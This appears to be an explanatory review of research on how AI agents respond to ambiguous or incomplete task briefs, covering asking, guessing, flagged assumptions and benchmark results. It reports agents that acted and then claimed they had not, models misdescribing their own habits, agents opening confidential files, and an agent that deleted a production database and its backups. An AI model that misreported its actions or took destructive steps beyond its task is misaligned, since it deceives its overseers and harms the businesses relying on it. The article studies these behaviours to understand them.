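# Asking or guessing: how AI agents handle ambiguous task briefs, alone and in chains

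## What can an agent do when its brief leaves something open?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools to read files, search, run code, fill in forms and send messages. People direct agents in ordinary language, and ordinary instructions leave things out. The writer may be in a hurry, may not know which details matter, or may assume something the agent has no way of knowing. Most of the research on how agents handle these gaps dates from 2025 and 2026.

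Suppose an office manager asks her assistant agent to order 20 laptops "with the usual warranty". The supplier sells one-year and three-year cover, and the company has bought both before. The assistant writes instructions for a purchasing agent, which writes instructions for a third agent that deals with the supplier. Meanwhile, the manager boards a long flight and switches off her phone.

She is the *principal*, the person or organisation for whom an agent works. Because the later agents take their instructions from other agents, we call her the *original principal*. A *brief* is the text of an agent's instructions. The order involves three briefs, only one of which she wrote. Agents that brief one another in series form a *chain*, and each handoff from one agent to the next is a *hop*, so this chain has two hops. An agent that divides a job and hands out the parts is an *orchestrator*,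 and the agents that receive the parts are *subagents*.

Each model runs inside a *harness*, the software that manages its context and tools. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in each of four harnesses. It describes the model as interpreting the available information and proposing actions, while the harness assembles that information and runs the loop of tool calls. An agent can ask its principal a question in the middle of a task only if the harness gives it a channel to do so.

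### Kinds of gap

A brief is *underspecified* when its text and the available context together do not settle what the principal wants. Each point left open is a *gap*.

Some gaps come from missing information and some from ambiguity. In the laptop brief, "usual" is ambiguous because the company's history supports two readings. If the manager had said nothing about a warranty, the information would be missing. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls a request ambiguous if it has several valid readings that each lead to a complete answer, and "underspecified" only if it lacks critical information and nobody can complete it until someone supplies that information. Huang and colleagues use "underspecified" for both, which is more practical because the two are often hard to tell apart. One could equally well say that the laptop brief is missing a number of years.

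Gaps also differ in what they concern. Huang and colleagues distinguish gaps in the goal (what the result should be), the context (which people, sources and inputs are involved) and the constraints (what the agent may and may not do). Variants of the laptop order illustrate each type.

| The gap concerns | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Sort out laptops for the new starters": buy, lease or reuse old stock? | The brief attaches a catalogue and a staff list and does not say what to do with them |
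| Context or inputs | "Use the same supplier as last time", when last time there were two | No delivery address |
| Constraints | "Get approval for large orders": are 20 laptops a large order? | The company has an approval rule and the brief does not mention it |

The categories overlap. Pu and colleagues built their scheme by going through 33 simulated office tasks and noting which missing details made agents fail or diverge. They use four categories because they separate inputs (which file, which database) from context (jargon, business rules, conventions). Under their scheme the warranty is arguably context, since "usual" points to a company convention, but the length of cover is also a numerical requirement, which would make it a constraint. The label matters less than the fact that nothing in the brief shows when a constraint is missing. An agent that has to send a report to "the team"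 can see that it doesn't know which team, but a brief that leaves out an approval rule looks complete.

Whether a brief is underspecified also depends on the context in which an agent receives it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) treats ambiguity as a property of language and underspecification as a property of a request in its context, so the same request can be underspecified in one setting and complete in another. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request, which could mean paying it, rejecting it or notifying the user. A standing instruction about such requests would settle the matter without any change to the user's wording. Similarly, the manager's brief for the laptop order is complete if the assistant can open a procurement policy that fixes three years of cover for every laptop. If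 the assistant then copies her sentence to the supplier-facing agent, which has no access to that policy, the brief is underspecified again.

### The possible responses

The most obvious option is to ask. A *clarification request* is an explicit question about the task, put to the principal or another agent. Huang and colleagues also count requests for permission, but exclude an agent's checks on its own work. An agent can *ask and wait* or *ask and carry on*. To ask and wait, the assistant writes "One year or three?" and holds the order until the manager lands and replies. To ask and carry on, it sends the same question, then collects quotes and checks stock while the warranty field stays blank. The agent can carry on only with the parts of the job that do not depend on the answer. If it places the order before the reply arrives, the question has had no effect on the order.

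It can also *investigate*, for instance by checking past purchase orders to see which cover the company normally buys. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) treats looking something up and asking as two acceptable ways to settle an unclear request, but looking something up can't always replace asking. The purchase orders might show three-year cover every time since 2023, or they might show no consistent pattern, which would leave the question open but give the agent somewhat more information.

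If the agent goes ahead with a *flagged assumption*, it orders three-year cover and states in the confirmation that it read "usual" as three years, and why, so that someone can correct it. With a *silent guess*, it orders three-year cover and says nothing. The two orders may be identical, but only the flagged assumption lets the manager, or the next agent in the chain, find out that there was a choice to make.

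Finally, the agent can *stop*. It places no order, reports that it could not establish the warranty term, and ends the task. Unlike an agent waiting for a reply, it has nothing pending, so someone has to start the job again.

Studies group these six responses differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), on agents that write long research reports, sorts responses by whether the agent asked, stated an assumption and proceeded, or showed no sign of recognising the gap. The last class is close to the silent guess, though the output alone doesn't show whether the agent missed the gap or noticed it and didn't mention it. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead records when an agent asks: before its first answer, after it, both or never. One of its cases fits none of the six responses neatly. Asked how to limit a child's tablet use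 automatically, a Claude model asked which device it was, while a GPT model gave instructions for several devices and asked nothing. Covering every reading is a sensible way to give advice, but it is less useful for a purchase, where somebody ends up paying for one warranty or the other.

### How researchers test agents

Most experiments start with a task that has a known correct result and remove information from the brief. In the laptop order, for example, "three-year warranty" would become "the usual warranty", and an automatic check would test whether the final order included a three-year warranty.

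*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard form of this design. The researchers took 500 reports of software problems, each with tests that show whether a repair works, and had the model GPT-4o condense each report into a vaguer summary. They then compared agents in three settings: with the full report, with only the summary, and with the summary plus the chance to question a *simulated user*, a second language model that held the full report. The drop in performance from the first setting to the second measures the effect of the lost information, and the rise from the second to the third measures how much asking recovers. The main comparison required the agents to interact, because otherwise the models mostly did not. It therefore measures how much answers help an agent, but not whether the agent would have asked unprompted. Pu and colleagues let the agents decide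 whether to ask, but told them that the task might lack critical information, which is a strong hint.

To remove details from a brief, *LHAW* first has a model list them and rate how much harm a wrong value would do and how easily an agent could infer the right one. The model then deletes details or makes them vaguer. In a spreadsheet task, for example, it might delete the exact colour code for the header cells or replace it with "a specific shade of blue". Repeated trial runs show whether the gap matters. If every run fails, the detail was critical, and if every run succeeds, agents can work it out. The trials also reveal removals that create no gap. Shortening "Find all users aged 18 to 34" to "find all users" produces a clear brief for a different task, so the agent has nothing to ask about.

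Deleting information from a brief can affect results differently from blurring it. Pu and colleagues tried both on the same office tasks with one model, Gemini 3 Flash. It succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 29.6% of the briefs with deletions and 19.2% of the blurred ones. The researchers suggest that a vague phrase such as "the file" leads the agent to make a confident wrong guess, while missing information might prompt it to ask. Using other models and tasks, Huang and colleagues found that missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, so it is too early to say that either kind of gap is generally worse.

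*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) checked whether the gaps researchers create by removing details from queries are real gaps. Two people read 100 reduced queries and judged that at least 96% of those in one half of the sample, and all of those in the other, warranted a question. However, both could see the complete queries, which makes it easier to call an omission important. Artificial gaps also differ from natural ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that software reports people had left underspecified still contained more code snippets, error messages and file references than the study's condensed versions, so an agent may have more to work with when a real reporter is vague.

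An agent can also succeed by luck. If it picks a warranty at random, it will be right about half the time, and checking the final order won't reveal whether it guessed or found out which one the user wanted. *EgoUseBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate websites while receiving a first-person camera view, includes a review of 78 successful runs on tasks that called for clarification. In 69 of them, the agent had chosen its item while at least two readings of the task were still possible. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring whether the agent asks before it first changes any data. It also includes unambiguous tasks to catch agents that ask needlessly.

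### The trouble with simulated users

Unlike the manager on her flight, a simulated user replies within seconds, normally has the right answer, and does not mind being asked. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user is meant to supply information, not to imitate a person. *SWE-Clar* (2026), where agents question a simulated client before building software, goes further. A supervising model checks every reply for accuracy and completeness before the agent receives it. This gives a cleaner measurement of what an agent does with good answers, but it makes the client less realistic.

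The best direct evidence on how much it matters that users are simulated comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding in up to 77.8%. The simulated customers were more polite and volunteered more details up front. Of the people's messages, 29.0% were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. The people were also acting a part, and the study does not cover coding or research tasks, so these figures can't be used to correct the results of the studies above. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), also on retail tasks, reports that simulated users overstate an agent's success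 on moderately difficult tasks and understate it on hard ones, and that success shifts by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model plays the user.

Simulated users sometimes answer agents' questions incorrectly. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), 78% of their answers added details absent from the task and 9% contradicted it. Cases with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others.

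Some researchers have tried to make simulated users more realistic. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) describes simulated users that go off topic or get angry at delays, and Song and colleagues modelled theirs on the writing style and feedback of people in real chat logs. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), M R, Cherep and colleagues trained a model to ask questions about image requests, using simulated users who could run out of patience. They then tested it in 456 sessions with 76 people, who wrote their own requests and could stop answering at any time. The trained model asked fewer questions and produced images that better matched the intended ones. This is encouraging for training in simulation, at least for tasks where the worst outcome is a poor image.

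An improved user simulator would still miss one effect of clarifying questions, which occurs after the user has answered them. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before the assistant recommended an option. That half were more satisfied, spent less time reviewing the recommendation and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it broke a requirement they had been given. They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had touched on. This suggests that a manager whose agent has just asked whether she wants laptop repairs done on site may be less likely to notice that the cover lasts only one year.

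## How often do agents ask, and how often do they guess?

In some studies agents almost never ask, and in others they ask or refuse most of the time. In one study, agents writing research reports asked about an underspecified query in at most 18% of runs, and in under 2% for most combinations of agent and query. In another, agents typically asked or refused in nearly two thirds of cases when they lacked a detail they needed, such as whose medical record to send. Much of this difference comes from what the researchers counted and how they set up the tasks.

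### Research reports

A deep research agent searches the web and scientific papers, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* tested three such agents. Two of them, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, are fairly small models trained for this work, and the third was GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's tools. None had a tool for asking questions, and their system prompts did not warn them that a query might be incomplete. An agent could still ask by returning a question instead of a report.

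To learn what people leave out of their queries, the team collected two weeks of queries from three junior researchers who used DR Tulu for their own work and reworded a query when the answer disappointed them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording added information missing from the first. Most often this was the scope of the question (a period, place or population), then precise technical terms, then preferences about the answer. The team used GPT-5.4 mini to remove the same kinds of information from the queries in three existing benchmarks, producing 1,922 underspecified variants, and to sort the agents' responses into the three classes in the table below. On a sample of about 192 responses, the model's labels agreed closely with human ones (Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

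The table covers the most heavily stripped queries, which had lost every kind of information they originally contained.

| Agent | Benchmark | Asked | Stated an assumption | No sign of recognising the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| DR Tulu | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
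| GPT-5.4 with tools | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

The agents rarely asked questions when a query had lost only one kind of information. DR Tulu asked in at most 0.4% of those runs. GPT-5.4 asked in 9.5% of runs on two of the benchmarks when the technical terms were vague, and otherwise in 2.1% or less. The agents stated assumptions more often, but how often depended heavily on the benchmark. DR Tulu stated one in about half of its runs on DeepResearch Bench and in about an eighth on the other two.

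The middle column may overstate how much users learn, because the classification was based on the agents' recorded reasoning as well as their final answers. Some of these assumptions might appear only in the reasoning, which a reader of the report would not see.

Most of the gaps affected how well the reports met the needs expressed in the complete query, as graded by Gemini 3.1 Pro. On ResearchQA, the heaviest stripping of the queries cut the average score by 60 to 65% for all three agents (DR Tulu fell from 0.79 to 0.29). Scores fell by 26 to 53% on ScholarQA-Bench and 40 to 45% on DeepResearch Bench. The share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly for the two agents where the researchers could measure it, so a report can be as well sourced as before and still address a different question.

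One query was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that controls bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When the query left out the surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

The search logs suggest how this happens. With stripped queries, the agents switched between facets of a topic more often and narrowed a search less often. More of their search terms appeared in neither the query nor anything they had retrieved, which the researchers interpret as the models relying on what they had learned in training. With the vaguest queries, the agents also found more new documents but did not use them more in later searches.

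In three of the four kinds of variant, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no sign of noticing the gap. This may be because agents are more likely to notice a gap when it is large, and the researchers suggest a similar explanation. The result therefore doesn't show that stating assumptions makes reports worse. A fair test would compare the two behaviours on the same gaps.

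### Everyday requests

Unlike the deep research agents, the agents that Song and colleagues tested had a tool for asking the user questions. The researchers ran 18 models three times on each of 86 open-ended tasks, such as planning, shopping and financial advice, for a total of 4,644 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol played the user and had private facts about the user's situation, some of which it revealed only if the agent asked.

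Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, labelled each run without knowing which model had produced it. It looked for the first missing fact that could change the result, then classified the agent's first reaction as asking and waiting, answering and asking at the same time, making an assumption and saying so, making one without saying so, or silently leaving out whatever depended on the fact. In a check covering all 23 behaviours in the study, the labels matched the majority view of three people in 83.5% of cases. The study does not report a separate agreement figure for missing information.

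Flagged assumptions made up 35.5% of the reactions to missing information, averaged over 14 of the models. The other 64.5% includes questions and omissions as well as unflagged assumptions, so it is not a guessing rate. Most GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, with exceptions among the smaller versions, while Qwen's and Google's models often left them unstated. In the researchers' example, a traveller without a car books accommodation based on an itinerary, then finds out that it was planned for someone with a car.

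On a separate measure, agents asked the user questions both before and after their first substantive answer in 15.9% of runs. This excludes runs where the agent asked only before or only after, so the share of runs with any question was probably higher.

A user can't find out how a model behaves by asking it. The researchers gave the same 14 models a multiple-choice questionnaire and told them to report their typical behaviour, not what an ideal assistant would do. In 62.1% of their replies, the models said they flag assumptions, compared with an observed rate of 35.5%. In 91.4% of replies, they said they ask questions both before and after the first answer, nearly six times the observed rate.

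### Tasks with a missing detail

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents hold back when they should in *AGENTABSTAIN*. They built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. One task in each pair is complete, and the other differs by a single change that gives the agent a reason not to proceed. These reasons fall into eight kinds, including contradictory instructions and broken tools. The most relevant here is a missing critical parameter, as when a user asks an agent to send "the patient's record" to an address without naming the patient.

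The researchers ran 17 models in four harnesses, once per task. To pass the version with the missing detail, an agent had to ask for clarification or explicitly refuse, without taking the action in question. A program checked the log for the action, and GPT-5.4 judged the agent's final message. Tasks that called only for information had no such action, so the result depended on the message alone.

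The resulting figures count refusals the same as questions, so they are not asking rates. The scoring is also stricter about assumptions than in the other two studies. An agent fails if it picks a patient, says which one it picked and sends the record, even though this report defines that as a flagged assumption.

The fairest figure for each model counts only the tasks it got right when no parameter was missing, so that it gets no credit for asking or refusing on tasks it could not do anyway. When a parameter was missing from these tasks, the models asked or refused in 36.9% (Gemini 3 Flash) to 76.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of cases, with a median of 64.3%.

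The models did worse when the instruction was ambiguous, such as a request to "clean up" a mailbox, which could mean archiving messages or deleting them. The median score was 48.9%, and 16 of the 17 models scored lower than they did on missing parameters. This fits Pu and colleagues' suggestion that vague wording makes confident guesses more likely. But the two categories contain different tasks, and each has only 30 to 39 pairs, so one task can move a score by about three percentage points.

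An agent that doesn't ask or refuse isn't always guessing. Across all eight categories, the agents held back correctly in 59.9% of runs and went ahead without objecting in 19.7%. In another 17.8%, they didn't take the action but never said so, which left the user with no explanation or question to answer. In the remaining 2.6%, they acted and then claimed they hadn't.

Liu and colleagues found almost no sign that agents are more careful when a mistake would change something in the world. GPT-5.4 classed the agent's final message as a question or refusal in 63.0% of the tasks that called for a change, such as a transfer or a deletion, and in 62.0% of those that called only for information.

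### Why the rates differ

| Study | Could the agent ask? | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* | No question tool, but it could return a question as its answer | A question before or instead of a full answer | 0 to 18.1%, depending on agent, benchmark and variant |
| Song and colleagues | Yes, with a tool and a simulated user | Questions both before and after the first answer | 15.9%, average of 14 models |
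| Liu and colleagues | Yes, but each task ended without a reply | A question or refusal over a missing parameter, without the action | 36.9 to 76.1%, depending on model |

Differences in counting explain part of the spread. Liu and colleagues counted questions and refusals together, so their figures for asking alone would be the same or lower. The kind of task probably matters too. An agent that has to send a patient's record needs to know which patient, so a missing name is hard to overlook. A research agent can run a search on even a vague query and write a fluent report on whatever it finds.

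The prompt can greatly change how often agents ask. Song and colleagues added an instruction telling two versions of Google's Gemma 4 model to ask a focused question before the first answer and another after it. The share of runs with questions at both points rose from 6.3% to 52.7% in the larger version and from 6.1% to 61.6% in the smaller one. These models can therefore ask at both points, even though they rarely did so without the instruction. Even with it, the larger version missed at least one of the two questions in nearly half of its runs. Pu and colleagues' hint that a task might lack critical information presumably made their agents ask more often too, but it is unclear how much more.

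These Gemma results also show that giving an agent a question tool is not enough to make it ask, because the tool was available throughout. The effect of the rest of the harness is harder to isolate. The best comparison comes from Huang and colleagues, whose models made requests at rates of 8.5 to 10.7% in three harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth. For their main results, Liu and colleagues ran each model in only one harness, so a difference between, say, a Claude and a Gemini model could come from either the model or the harness.

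Models nevertheless seem to have distinct habits. Song and colleagues built a behavioural profile of each model from half of the tasks and matched it to the closest profile built from the other half. The match was the same model about 90% of the time, and otherwise a model from the same family. These profiles cover all 23 behaviours, of which asking is a small part. They were also hard to change by training. When the researchers trained the smaller Gemma model on runs by Claude Opus 5, its overall profile did not move meaningfully closer to Claude's.

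Newer models do not reliably hold back more than older ones. Liu and colleagues compared successive models within four families. Claude and Gemini models had become better at holding back when they should, by 13 and 22 percentage points, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become better at completing tasks but worse at holding back. The two best models overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, had nearly identical scores for getting both halves of a pair right. Claude held back correctly more often (79.0% against 65.4%) but passed fewer of the complete tasks (76.5% against 90.5%). Some of those failures may have been needless questions or refusals, but agents can also fail complete tasks in other ways.

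Most of these results come from one run per task, so small differences between models mean little. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test three times with two of the models, individual task outcomes often changed, but the overall score shifted by about three percentage points or less.

All of these rates come from test tasks and may not apply to coding agents in everyday use. A coding agent can often settle a question by reading the existing code or running the tests. Its system prompt may encourage or discourage questions, and the user may step in before the agent asks. These conditions could make agents ask more or less often than they do in tests.

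The query logs in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* come from real work and show how people repair vague requests, but they don't measure how often agents ask about them. Participants shared only conversations in which the first answer had fallen short, so the share of queries that lacked something, 176 out of 203, doesn't represent all queries. DR Tulu also didn't accept follow-up messages, so users could have answered a question from it only by writing a new query from scratch.

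### What a low asking rate leaves open

One assistant might find three-year cover in the old purchase orders, while another picks three years without looking. Both order the laptops without asking a question, so their asking rates are identical, and only a record of what each one looked up would show which one guessed.

Some gaps in a brief need neither a question nor a search. One query in the deep research study was about how the drug methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema. When the severity was removed from the query, DR Tulu's report still covered moderate and severe cases and kept its perfect score. In another pair of queries, the report for the version with vaguer chemical terms scored higher. Missing preferences generally did less harm than missing scope or terminology, and in many of the comparisons the loss was not statistically significant. An agent that asked about every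 preference would often have interrupted the user for little benefit.

Even so, the agents in that study can't have found the answers themselves in most of the cases where they didn't ask, or their scores would not have fallen so far. A web search can show what researchers have written about tranexamic acid, but not which operation the user had in mind. Searching would not have helped much with the everyday tasks either, because the missing facts concerned the user's own circumstances.

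## What does a wrong guess cost?

Suppose the purchasing agent in the laptop order has to guess which warranty the manager meant. If it picks a term that the supplier doesn't offer, the order may fail. If it collects quotes for every possible term, most of that work is wasted. If it orders one-year cover when she wanted three years, the finished order looks right, and the mistake may go unnoticed until a laptop breaks in its second year.

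Which of these consequences is most likely depends on what the brief leaves open. The best evidence comes from *AM-Bench*, where Huang and colleagues created different gaps in the same 48 tasks, such as writing a sales report, setting folder permissions or scheduling a meeting. Each task has a full brief and six underspecified versions, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. Five models in four harnesses attempted every version three times, for 20,160 runs. The agents could ask questions, but nobody replied.

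A run succeeded only if a program confirmed that the agent had finished the task, including any required intermediate steps, and had obeyed the rules in the full brief. The researchers applied the same standard to all seven versions, even when the agent had never seen the goal or the rules. The last column of the table gives the average number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, as a rough measure of effort.

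| Brief | Finished | Obeyed the rules | Succeeded (both) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126,700 |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119,500 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,100 |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125,900 |
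| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,100 |

### Failed work

Agents left the most work unfinished when the goal was unclear or missing. In one task, the agent must count the lines in a file and submit the number. The ambiguous version asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with the missing goal only names the file. A word count would be a reasonable response to the ambiguous version, but it would fail the check.

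Some of these runs failed because the agent asked a question and nobody answered, not because it guessed wrong. Agents asked a question in 31.8% of the runs with a missing goal, and nearly all of those runs failed. The researchers looked more closely at 141 missing-goal runs from one pairing, the model GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness. Of these, 112 ended unfinished without breaking a rule, and the agent had asked a question in 55 of those 112. The 12.5% success rate therefore reflects how often agents succeed when nobody supplies the missing goal, whether they guess, ask or give up.

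Ambiguous goals produced something closer to wrong guesses. In the same pairing, the agent used tools that served a different goal in 72.8% of runs when the goal was ambiguous, compared with 27.2% when it was missing and 4.9% with the full brief. Success was also less consistent across attempts. With an ambiguous goal, 39.7% of the combinations of task, model and harness succeeded at least once in three attempts, but only 10.8% succeeded every time. With the full brief, the figures were 85.0% and 67.0%.

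An agent that does well with complete briefs won't necessarily do well with incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models with the full brief, but the lowest averages across the six underspecified versions (17.0% and 13.6%). DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest average, at 24.8%. It also asked questions more often than either GPT model, so unanswered questions don't explain the difference.

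### Wasted work

Gaps in the context added the most work. The full brief for the sales report, for example, limits the agent to the authoritative data source, while the ambiguous version refers to "available task sources", so the agent has to work out which of several sources to trust. Across all tasks, ambiguous context raised average token use by about 69% and the average number of turns from 7.2 to 10.0. The share of runs that hit the five-minute time limit rose from 3.9% to 9.5%.

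Huang and colleagues suggest that agents spend this extra effort finding and comparing sources. The detailed records for GLM-5.3 in Codex fit that explanation. The agent consulted irrelevant sources in 75.3% of runs with ambiguous context, but in only 1.2% of runs with the full brief. It still finished the task in about half of the runs where it consulted irrelevant sources, so a context gap can waste work without causing a failure.

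A run that uses few tokens may still fail. When the brief lacked a goal, the median run used 58,400 tokens, compared with 74,300 for the full brief, but almost none of the runs below the 58,400 median finished the task. The tenth of missing-goal runs that used the most tokens averaged about 510,000, and 82% of them didn't finish either. Token counts also leave out the time people spend finding and correcting mistakes, and an agent that starts before a late answer arrives may have to redo its work.

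### Finished work that breaks an unstated rule

When the brief left out the constraints, agents finished the task in 77.5% of runs, slightly more often than with the full brief. They obeyed the constraints in only 4.7% of runs, and no run did both. Someone who checked only whether the task was finished would have concluded that leaving out the constraints did no harm.

An agent can fail a compliance check without any sign of it in the output. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a report on website access logs 12 times across two harnesses, six times with the full brief and six with ambiguous constraints. All 12 reports were identical byte for byte, but five of the runs failed the compliance check. In one of those five, the agent had opened a file containing secret material that it did not need for the report.

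The zero for missing constraints needs careful reading because the agents were scored on rules they had never seen. In the meeting task, the agent has to find three possible slots and draft an invitation. Under the full brief, it may not open protected profiles or "validation packets", and the descriptions of the tools that open them include warnings that the contents are private and unnecessary. The version with missing constraints omits the ban and the warnings. It also adds an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", so an agent that follows this instruction breaks a rule.

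The researchers' guidelines for writing these versions allowed such invitations, so the zero partly reflects how they wrote the briefs and scored the runs. It is a poor measure of the agents' judgement, and it probably overstates the risk to principals, since few people who forget to mention a rule also invite the agent to break it.

The version with ambiguous constraints is a somewhat fairer test. In the meeting task, this version tells the agent not to retrieve anything clearly secret, but the tool descriptions present the forbidden files as part of the submission process. Across all tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents broke a rule in just over half of the runs they finished.

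*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) calls the general problem a "policy-invisible violation", an action that looks normal and has the user's approval but breaks an organisation's policy because the agent can't see the facts that determine whether it is allowed. Reading the brief more carefully would not prevent such a violation, but a question might, if something prompted the agent to ask.

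Agents also miss unstated requirements that they could have discovered. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios built around the kinds of actions available on an iPhone. For instance, a request to delete old documents to free up space implicitly excludes active projects and files without a backup. The best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of the scenarios.

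The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed. This makes the test harder than ordinary requests, so the pass rate is a poor guide to everyday use. In every scenario, at least one model had also met all the requirements, which is not true of *AM-Bench*'s missing constraints.

### What answers might have recovered

Because nobody answered the agents' questions in *AM-Bench*, Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have been worth. They took each run in which the agent had asked something and replaced its result with the average of three runs with the full brief, using the same task, model and harness. All other runs kept their original results. In symbols, the estimated result of a run is

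(1 − C) × J + C × F

where C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the success rate of the matching runs with the full brief. If an agent asked about the goal and failed, but succeeded in two of its three runs with the full brief, the failed run counts as two thirds of a success.

| Gap | Runs with a question | Share of those runs rescued by an answer (estimate) | Gain in overall success (percentage points) |
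|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2% | 52.5% | 6.6 |
| Missing goal | 31.8% | 76.4% | 24.1 |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7% | 58.3% | 6.6 |
| Missing context | 15.6% | 63.0% | 9.6 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 5.8% | 55.4% | 3.1 |
| Missing constraints | 4.9% | 64.8% | 3.2 |

The gain is roughly the product of the two middle columns, minus a small correction for runs that succeeded even though nobody answered. It is smallest for constraints because the agents rarely asked. When constraints were missing, their questions covered only 4.2% of the failures that a complete brief could have prevented, compared with 37.0% for missing goals, as one would expect if nothing in the brief shows that a rule is missing. When the agents did ask about constraints, an answer would have rescued about as large a share of the runs as it would for context.

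These estimates are optimistic about how much the agents' questions would have helped. They assume that any question, however narrow, would have brought back all the missing information, and that the agent would then have worked as if it had known everything from the start. They also don't count rules the agent broke before asking, even though an answer can't undo opening a confidential file. Experiments with live answers avoid these assumptions. But the estimates count only the questions agents chose to ask, so an agent that asked more often could gain more.

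### When guessing is harmless

Some gaps cost nothing. *LHAW* sorts gaps by their consequences, which Pu and colleagues measured by running agents on the reduced briefs. To choose which details to remove, they combined the model's ratings of each detail, for the harm of a wrong value (criticality) and the ease of inferring the right one (guessability), into a priority score:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

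Each rating is 0, 0.5 or 1. The exact name of an output file might score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because the agent can't find it anywhere. The name of an input file might score 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent could list the files in the folder.

The researchers deleted one or two details from each brief, drawing on three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (tasks with many connected tools), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs). They classed a gap as *outcome-critical* if every trial failed, *divergent* if some trials succeeded and the results varied, and *benign* if every trial succeeded. They then selected 285 of the reduced briefs.

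The table shows how often agents solved a task at least once in three attempts, first with the full brief and then with the reduced one. None of these agents could ask questions. The ranges cover five models on the first two benchmarks and four on the third.

| Class of gap | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 88–100% → 8–14% | 45–63% → 2–15% | 72–96% → 0–45% |
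| Divergent | 83–100% → 53–77% | 60–77% → 36–53% | 84–94% → 82–100% |
| Benign | 90–100% → 90–100% | 80–100% → 73–90% | 91–100% → 89–100% |

Benign gaps made almost no difference on MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro. An answer from the user could hardly have improved the results, so asking would have been a needless interruption. Some of these agents were probably not guessing, because they could find the missing detail in their files or tools, or fall back on an obvious default.

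The overall pattern is partly a result of how the researchers defined the classes, which they based on agents' performance. The exceptions are more informative. For the office tasks, the classes came from trials with one model, Gemini 3 Flash, but on the 15 briefs with benign gaps, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both dropped from 100% to 73%. That is only about four briefs each, but it suggests that a gap that is harmless for one agent can hurt another's performance.

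Scoring agents on their best of three attempts also makes divergent gaps look less harmful than they are. An agent that guesses correctly in only one of three attempts gets full credit, but a user who runs it once will probably get a wrong result.

This study can't show how many gaps in ordinary briefs are benign. Only 15 of the 233 reduced briefs for the office tasks had benign gaps, but the researchers had deliberately removed details that seemed important and hard to guess.

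A gap can also look harmless because nobody checks for damage. *AM-Bench*'s missing constraints would have looked that way if it had tested only whether agents finished the work.

### Acting on the wrong target

Mistakes are more serious when an agent changes a working system. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 incident at PocketOS. An agent was reportedly working on a task in a staging environment (a copy of the system used for testing) when it deleted the company's production database and backups. This disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

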